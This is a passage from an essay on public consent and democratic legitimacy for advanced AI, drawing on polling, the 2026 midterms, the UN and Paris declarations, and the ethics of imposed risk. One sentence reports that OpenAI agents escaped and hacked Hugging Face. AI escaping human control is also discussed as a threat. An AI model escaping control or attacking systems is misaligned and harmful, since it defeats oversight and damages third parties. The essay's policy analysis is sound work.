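A global vote would also need a rule for how much each vote counts. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. The seven most populous states contain just over half the world's people but have less than 4% of the votes, while states with about 8% of the population could form a two-thirds majority. If each person had one vote instead, Barbados would have roughly one vote in 29,000, and large countries could ignore it.

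Counting people treats individuals as equals wherever they live, while counting states lets small nations defend interests that larger ones would overlook. But counting states assumes that a government speaks for its population, which is doubtful where people can't remove that government.

In 1946, the British scientist Lionel Penrose worked out a rule between the two. A voter decides how a country votes only if everyone else splits evenly. If N people vote and each is equally likely to say yes or no, the chance of an even split is about

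√(2 / (πN))

A person in a country with four times as many voters therefore has half the chance of being decisive. Individuals would have equal influence over the final outcome if each country's voting power were proportional to the square root of its population. India has about 5,200 times as many people as Barbados, so it would have about 72 times as much power. But the calculation assumes that people vote at random, which real voters don't do, and it means little for a country without free elections. Someone would also have to choose between these rules, which raises Whelan's problem again.

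### What makes someone a representative

Most people will never take part directly in a decision about AI, so others will act or speak for them. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several senses of representation. People can authorise a representative beforehand and hold that person accountable afterwards. A representative can also resemble them, as a good sample resembles a population. Or a representative can act for people by serving their interests and responding to their wishes, and should have good reasons to offer when those interests and wishes conflict.

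| Who speaks | Who authorises them | Who can hold them accountable | How closely they resemble the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Voters | Voters and courts | Not closely |
| AI company | Owners and directors | Owners, customers and regulators | Not closely |
| Campaign group or open letter | Donors, members or signatories | Donors and members | Usually not closely |
| Pollster | Clients | Clients and rival pollsters | Closely, if the sample is good |
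| Citizens' assembly | Whoever convenes it | Almost nobody, once it disbands | Fairly closely |
| United Nations | Member governments | Member governments | By country, not by person |

Poll respondents, members of citizens' assemblies and elected governments each fail at least one test for representing the public. Respondents may resemble the public closely, but nobody chose them to speak for anyone else. Assembly members have a stronger claim because they accept a public task, though Lafont objects to the public deferring blindly to them. Elected governments have the strongest authorisation and accountability, but only in relation to their own voters, so an American president has little electoral reason to consider people in Barbados.

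AI companies sometimes claim to act for everyone. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Humanity didn't appoint the company and can't dismiss its directors. Customers can leave, but people who never used its products don't have that option. Company leaders can still meet Pitkin's last test by acting in the public's interest, and those who have called for slower development are closer to majority opinion than many politicians are. But the public can't make them continue if they change their minds.

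### Judging a claim to speak for others

In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward studied how people claim that they or others represent a group. Each claim has a maker, a supposed representative, a description of the group and an audience. The real group is always more varied than the description. Saward thinks the group's members should judge whether to accept the claim, so an audience's approval isn't enough.

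In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a prohibition. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told companies and governments that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's poll had found 5% support for unregulated development, and Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as opposed. But that 95% includes some people who were content with development under current conditions, and another 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous. The 64% who wanted a ban or proof of safety first would have been a better basis for his claim.

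Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, claimed even broader support. The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI companies were "wildly out of step with what the public wants", and with what scientists think is safe and religious leaders feel is right. The poll is evidence only of what the public wants. The signatures show what particular scientists and clergy think, but signing a letter doesn't authorise anyone to speak for a profession or a faith.

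Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* said that the public broadly agreed with the celebrity signatories, and disclosed that the Future of Life Institute is a donor to its publisher. Public agreement makes the signatories' position more representative, but it doesn't give them the authority to speak for the public.

Campaigners still have a good defence for speaking on behalf of people who didn't elect them. Abolitionists spoke for enslaved people who had no vote, and few people now think they were wrong to do so without being elected. Foreigners, children and future people also have no vote on American AI policy, so unelected advocates may be the only ones they have. The defence is strongest when advocates admit that they appointed themselves, and weaker when they speak for American adults, who can vote and may disagree with them.

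### Whom Americans trust with AI

Few Americans trust the people making the main decisions about AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much" and only 3% had a lot. Politicians do little better. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

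This distrust is consistent with a December 2025 Fox News poll, in which 61% of voters wanted a public authority to oversee AI. State governments had 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, according to Balara. The technology industry was the most popular single answer, at 28%, only because supporters of government oversight were split among three options.

Balara also reports that in May 2026, when voters could assign responsibility to more than one body, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of it, 51% said the federal government should and 39% said state governments should. These answers are compatible with Quinnipiac's, because people can think a company has a duty to make its product safe without trusting it to decide what counts as safe.

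Fox News didn't offer scientific bodies as an answer to either of its questions. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents preferred international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to technology companies, which came fourth. Adults who knew least about AI's abilities put the companies first. About one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with 35% of people who had never used AI. Scientific organisations may be popular partly because they have never had to make an unpopular decision about AI. They would also be the hardest of these bodies for voters to remove.

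### What the 2026 midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that voters backed guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Trahan was elected to represent one Massachusetts district, and her claim about voters nationwide depends on whether those voters were voting for guardrails.

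AI was part of the campaign. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. The group argues that so many campaigns wouldn't have paid for this message unless their own polling supported it. The spending is reasonable evidence that the message was popular, but the most common theme was the cost of living or corruption, not the danger of advanced AI.

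Exit polls can support different views of how much AI mattered to voters. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that NBC found 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports from NBC's exit polls that voters were most concerned about the economy. Both findings can be true, especially if people blamed data centres for their electricity bills.

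Journalists disagree about how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) adds that the winning Democrats differ greatly from one another and have little consensus. So even if AI moved many votes, voters didn't choose a particular AI policy.

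Election results for candidates whom AI money helped or opposed are weaker evidence of public opinion on AI than campaigners suggest. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) lost. The pro-safety group Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, but Republicans lost in many places that year. Gage also reports that groups favouring safety or opposing the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by groups on the industry's side, so voters weren't simply resisting the bigger spender.

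Two of the populist groups opposed 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. If each candidate already had a 90% chance of losing, and the races were independent, all 11 would lose about 31% of the time without the groups' opposition. A national swing affects many races at once, which makes it even more likely that all 11 would lose.

Local ballot measures are much better evidence. Gage counts 41 measures on data centres in ten states, 40 of which went against the industry. Voters answered a specific question about land near their homes, and their answer had legal force, which no poll result has. But voters can reject a data centre because of noise or water use without having a view on superintelligence. Any effect on the pace of AI depends on whether companies can build elsewhere.

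### Whether policy follows majority opinion

Majority support doesn't reliably change the law in the United States. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared public opinion with policy on 1,779 proposals from 1981 to 2002. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Once Gilens and Page accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, average citizens' preferences had almost no separate effect.

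Other researchers think ordinary people matter more than this suggests. Using the same data, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. Middle-income Americans therefore often get what they want, though perhaps because the rich want it too. Page and Robert Shapiro had earlier studied changes in opinion from 1935 to 1979. Where policy also changed, it moved in the same direction about two thirds of the time, although politicians may sometimes have led opinion rather than followed it.

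AI policy has moved with public opinion on data centres, but less clearly on advanced AI. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* reports that most Democrats asked in late 2025 rejected Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres. By autumn 2026, candidates in both parties supported local pauses, New York had passed a one-year moratorium, and the governor of Illinois had revoked tax breaks. A Fox News poll had found that 70% of voters opposed a data centre in their community.

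When Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's call to halt development of AI that humans can't control, none embraced it and about half didn't respond. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, replied, "A pause is fine — but then what?" The candidates may have been avoiding a fight with a rich industry. They may also have noticed that many voters who dislike data centres prefer safety rules to a pause. On Pitkin's account, a representative may go against public opinion for good reasons, but the candidates who didn't respond gave no reasons that anyone could judge.

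### Who speaks for the world

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that at the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that the companies building AI must also be accountable. He argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented.

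The UN includes countries that other bodies leave out. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its July dialogue on AI had never taken part in a discussion on the subject. But its members are governments, some of them unelected, and even an elected government may speak for little more than half its voters. The world's people also can't hold Guterres to his deadline, because member states choose the Secretary-General and he leaves office at the end of December. Americans are divided over whether to work with other countries on AI regulation. In the May Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with them, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

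The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, comes from a much smaller group. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that six countries and ten companies signed at first. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain together have less than 2% of the world's people. The text published by Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. Macron later put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signatories.

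The declaration begins with "our shared interest and common responsibility", and "our" includes elected leaders, the rulers of Bahrain and the heads of companies that those governments are supposed to oversee. Including companies has a practical advantage because OpenAI and Anthropic can change how they build AI, which most governments can't do. The companies promised to create ways to shut down their models and to support independent testing "where appropriate". But the declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French group CeSIA says it lacks force. People harmed by a company's model could cite the promise, but the declaration gives them no way to enforce it.

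Giving more countries a voice might not strengthen the case for a pause. At the Barbados summit, Guterres said AI models must not advance faster than people's ability to control their safety, but participants also wanted shared computing power and more investment in poorer countries. Mottley said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Campaigners who say humanity wants AI to slow down would have to persuade people who have had little access to AI so far and may want more.

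## What public consent to advanced AI would require

Campaigners who complain that nobody asked the public about superintelligence imply that the public could have said yes. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes a form of public consent a formal condition. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: most scientists agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and the project has "strong public buy-in". An unwilling public could therefore keep the prohibition in place even after scientists reached that consensus.

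Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" in a Future of Life Institute press release, describing it as only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description leaves out the second condition, since a company could have excellent safety measures without ever consulting the public.

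### Objections to the statement

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the statement with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast hosted by Shapira. Ball argued that a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any plausible definition would cover systems people would want. His example was an AI that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and was better than anyone at law and coding, but threatened nobody. He also said researchers can't learn whether a superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt some approved group, which would then have a monopoly.

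Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. Regulators could list the harms society won't accept, and companies would have to convince independent experts that the risks were small enough, as they do with medicines and nuclear reactors. This approach addresses the problem of definition better than the problem of monopoly. It also covers only the first condition, because drug regulators don't ask the public to approve each medicine. Patients can refuse a drug, but nobody could refuse a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

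Other critics reject the whole approach. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) argues that such proposals rest on speculation and that audits and incident monitoring would be better. A reader commenting on thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Thezvi, who signed the statement, sees it as a way for people to learn how many others oppose building superintelligence under present circumstances. "Strong public buy-in" can stay vague for that purpose, but a law would have to be more exact.

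### What would count as buy-in

A legislator drafting the second condition would have to decide whose agreement counts, how large a majority is "strong", how much people need to know, and whether they can change their minds. The table applies four possible tests to existing survey results.

| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most American adults accept superhuman AI on present terms | 16% were content with normal business processes or the fastest possible development | Fails |
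| Fewer than half of American adults put stopping first | 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI and 47% chose slowing down | Passes |
| Most American adults would accept superhuman AI once developers could control it and make it safe | Between 50% and 70% | Close to the line |
| A solid majority of the world's people consents | No survey has asked | Unknown |

The third range comes from the poll in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The 64% who wanted limits included 30% who said "never", which leaves 34% who would presumably accept superhuman AI once it was safe. Adding the 16% who were already content brings the total to 50%. If the remaining 20% also accepted it, the total would be 70%. So a two-thirds requirement might or might not be met even after the scientists were satisfied.

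The second test is the weakest because it treats a lack of objection as consent, which favours whoever is already building AI. The Quinnipiac University question behind it was also about powerful AI systems in general, and people might be less tolerant of superintelligence. The fourth test comes from *Full speed ahead!*, in which the Swedish mathematician Häggström writes that consent from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. Its result could depend on China and India, where the preference for safety over innovation was small.

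None of these figures shows a considered judgement, and no deliberative poll has produced one. A test of consent that only counted answers would also reward good advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom thezvi quotes, remembers hearing at the company, "We need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

Frequent polling also raises the chance of ending the prohibition by mistake. Suppose true support is 49% and each poll has AP-NORC's margin of error of 2.9 points. Each poll would then have about a 25% chance of showing a majority. If the prohibition ended as soon as any poll showed a majority, five polls would have a 76% chance of ending it, even though most people were opposed. Requiring a majority in three successive polls would cut the chance of a mistake to under 2% for any given set of three.

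Withdrawing consent is harder still. A patient can back out until the operation starts, but the public could do so only while people could still shut the system down. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that permission for one release also can't cover all later ones, because the risks accumulate. If each new system had a 2% chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be about 49% (0.98³⁵).

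The Sanders and Casar bill avoids these difficulties by giving the public no role in the procedure. Its summary gives no condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence, so Congress would have to repeal the law to allow the technology, even if most Americans came to want it. The separate pause on advanced AI would also end without any test of public opinion.

### The argument from imposed risk

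Häggström asks readers to imagine a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. It would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver did at least ask. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. The complaint can be set out as an argument:

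1. Advanced AI may gravely harm everyone.
2. Imposing a grave risk on people requires their consent or a fair procedure.
3. AI companies have obtained neither.
4. So development should wait until they have.

Many people building advanced AI have accepted the first premise. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, which ranks the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ball thinks nobody has explained persuasively how extinction would happen. In December 2025, ITIF described current systems as tools, "not autonomous threats". That description is harder to defend now that OpenAI's escaped agents have hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. The attack is poor evidence that AI could kill everyone, but the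 premise requires only that the risk be too large to ignore. Häggström calculates that even a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. He is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, but he puts the actual risk in double-digit percentages.

#### Consent and ordinary risks

Traffic poses a problem for the second premise, which otherwise looks obvious. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian there will die, and no driver asks the pedestrians for consent first. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a probability of harm would still violate someone's rights. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, notes that many philosophers accept a right not to be put at risk but face well-known puzzles when they try to say what it involves.

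If everyone had to agree, almost nothing could go ahead. Even if only one person in a million refused to accept advanced AI, 8,000 people would each hold a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk warns that such a rule would produce "a society of stalemates". Häggström accepts this and replaces individual informed consent with democratic consent as the standard for AI, so the premise has to include "or a fair procedure".

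Philosophers have also tried replacing actual consent with hypothetical consent by asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. John Harsanyi thought they would pick whatever had the best expected result, which might favour a gamble on superintelligence. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. The encyclopedia's entry expresses doubt that this thought experiment helps with real risks, where people face a different kind of uncertainty.

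The entry's own, more useful suggestion is to treat protection from risk as a right that others may override if the risk belongs to a fair system of exchange. Pedestrians, for example, accept the risk from other people's driving and are allowed to drive too. Advanced AI fits this badly, since a few companies create the risk and most of the people exposed can't impose anything comparable in return. Defenders of development can reply that people could receive a different kind of benefit in exchange. If AI cured common diseases and the cures reached everyone, the people who bore the risk would share the benefit. The case for imposing the risk would then depend partly on how the benefits are distributed, which no company can guarantee alone.

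#### Whether anyone has already agreed

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes an old remark of Altman's about letting people elect representatives to a governance board. It goes too far in claiming that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public's opinion. Anthropic has let members of the public help draft principles for a model, an experiment that Abiri (2026) discusses in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*. But choosing how a chatbot should behave is different from choosing whether to build much stronger systems. Abiri adds that a company can publish its principles and think hard about them without acquiring any democratic authority.

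A better objection to the third premise is that elected governments have already given permission. Legislators know what the companies are trying to build and could forbid it. Ball told Shapira that people should be free to develop and release new technology unless they act with gross negligence or reckless disregard, in which case the courts can make them pay. On this view, if the law permits something, the fair procedure has already been followed and companies don't need a second one. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were extinct, and Ball conceded that liability doesn't help in that case.

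Legal permission gives companies a reasonable answer to the charge that they are acting like outlaws, but it is a weak form of consent. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters understand it. The 2026 midterms came closer to that than any earlier American election, but they gave voters no clear choice about superintelligence. Congress also cannot consent for people in other countries, who would be exposed to the same danger.

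#### The cost of waiting

The most serious objection is to the step from the premises to the conclusion. Delay also harms people, and supporters of a pause haven't asked those people for permission either. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) argues that a ban would delay medical breakthroughs. About 170,000 people die every day, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of the causes. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

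In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The model also compares launching now with never launching, and it counts only people already alive. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, he often finds that a delay is worthwhile, usually of less than ten years.

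About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's eight billion. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, by this rough count a one-year pause would save more people alive today than would die because of the delay, provided it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 20% might well expect a year of safety work to lower it by that much, but someone who agrees with Ball that researchers learn about safety mainly by building might not.

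Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. The surgery comparison makes the omission stand out, because a surgeon needs the patient's agreement however good the odds are. But surgeons can operate on only the patients who agree. With superintelligence, a dying woman who wants to take the gamble can't do so without imposing it on people who refuse, and protecting them means denying it to her. A launch and a legal ban each force one group's choice on the other. Supporters of waiting can reply that a pause is reversible, unlike extinction, but people who die during the pause won't benefit when it ends. The argument from imposed risk therefore better supports the claim that companies shouldn't decide alone than the claim that development must stop in the meantime.

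### Experts and acceptable risk

If the decision depends on the chance of catastrophe, it should arguably be left to people who can estimate that chance. Few passengers could judge whether an aircraft engine is safe, and few people would want them to vote on it. The public can also choose to rely on experts, and the Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that many Americans would.

Two people can agree on the chance of disaster and still disagree about what to do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for AI's benefits, and Häggström reports that Aaronson put his own at 2%. If the risk were 1%, someone whose limit was 0.1% would want to stop while Aaronson would continue, and no further experiment would show which was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on risk gives a similar example,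 a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty. The second option has half the expected deaths, but a cautious person may still choose the first to avoid the larger disaster.

The people who build AI may have unusual values. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that a large fraction of them lean towards utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, and that some might risk human extinction for a future full of happy AIs. The article is an opinion piece by a critic, and most staff may not hold these views. Even so, an expert who gives the public only a verdict of "safe enough" combines an estimate of the risk with a personal limit on how much risk is acceptable, and readers can't tell how much each contributed to the verdict.

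Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that an expert's exact probability doesn't remove the uncertainty for anyone who isn't fully convinced the expert is right. Politicians would still have to decide how far to trust the estimate.

Some philosophers think that making better decisions isn't enough to give an AI legitimate authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a 2026 paper on whether a superintelligence could rightfully govern, distinguishes the quality of an agent's policies from its right to impose them. It draws on Thomas Christiano's view that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly holds that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation, such as an election. On that view, the public can let experts assess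 safety and still keep its authority, provided it can withdraw the delegation.

The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence don't divide neatly into a safety question for scientists and a decision for the public about whether to go ahead, because "safely" already implies a limit on acceptable risk. Somebody has to choose that limit, just as somebody chose the safety standard for reactors that Tegmark cited to Ball, of less than one meltdown in 10,000 years.

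### When a majority is likely to be right

There is also a mathematical argument for trusting large groups on questions of fact. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered voters choosing between two answers, one of them correct. Suppose each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right when at least 501 of them are, which has the probability

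P = Σ C(1001, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 501 to 1,001

where C(1001, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 1,001. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 such voters the figure is about 98%, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. The theorem works against the public when voters do slightly worse than a coin. At 49%, a majority of 1,001 is right only about 26% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse.

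A small group can be as accurate as a much larger one if its members are right more often. Eleven independent experts who are each right 70% of the time will reach a correct majority about 92% of the time. Matching that would take roughly 5,000 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time. So Condorcet's jury theorem is not a reason to trust the public over experts without some evidence of how competent each group is.

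The jury theorem's assumption that votes are independent is also unrealistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting doesn't make votes independent, because voters can share the same evidence and ways of thinking. Americans judging the danger of AI have read similar headlines and seen similar films. Suppose the news about AI is sound 60% of the time and misleading 40% of the time, and each voter has a 55% chance of being right when it is sound and a 45% chance when it is misleading. A majority of 1,001 voters is then almost always right when the news is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 60% of the time, and adding more voters doesn't help. If the votes were independent and each voter had the same average chance of being right, 51%, the majority would be right 74% of the time.

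Experts' opinions are not fully independent either. AI researchers read the same papers, and many work for the same few companies, so agreement among a hundred of them may be much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who formed their views separately.

The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, such as whether a company can control its system. There may be no such answer to whether a cure for Alzheimer's disease is worth a 1% risk of extinction. On that question, the public's claim to a say has to rest on the fact that people's own lives are at stake.

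### Evidence, constraint, mandate or veto

People who think public opinion should matter disagree about what role it should have. Some treat it as evidence that officials should consider but may decide against. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* defends this role for the collective judgements that AI tools help to produce, and warns that making them binding would be "profoundly disempowering". This role requires the least of a poll, which needs only a good sample and a fair question.

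Others see opinion as a limit on what leaders can get away with. In the remark Kokotajlo remembers from OpenAI, the speaker added that otherwise the public would be angry and "not let us build it". Ball defends a similar view of government, telling Robert Wiblin in an interview that democratic government is meant to respond to the people's impulses. That works when harm comes gradually, as it has with data centres, where local anger led to moratoriums, but it works badly if the first great harm could leave the public no chance to react.

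A mandate is stronger than consent because it is an instruction to leaders. The Future of Life Institute called its poll "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders". The poll can't establish one, because its 64% combines supporters of a permanent ban with supporters of a conditional one, and a legislature can't enact both. Bernie Sanders said in the Axios report on his bill that Americans and people throughout the world "must determine that future", but the bill gives people in other countries no vote.

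The Statement on Superintelligence would give the public a veto, and so would Häggström's demand for a worldwide majority. A veto takes less agreement than a mandate, since people can refuse the same proposal for different reasons and want different things in its place. Existing polls therefore come closer to supporting a veto than a mandate. Few Americans were content with superhuman AI on present terms, and they would still be a minority if everyone who gave an unclear answer joined them. To turn that refusal into a veto, Congress would have to give it legal force and decide who asks the question, how often and in what words. An American veto would not bind laboratories abroad, whose governments might never ask their own citizens.
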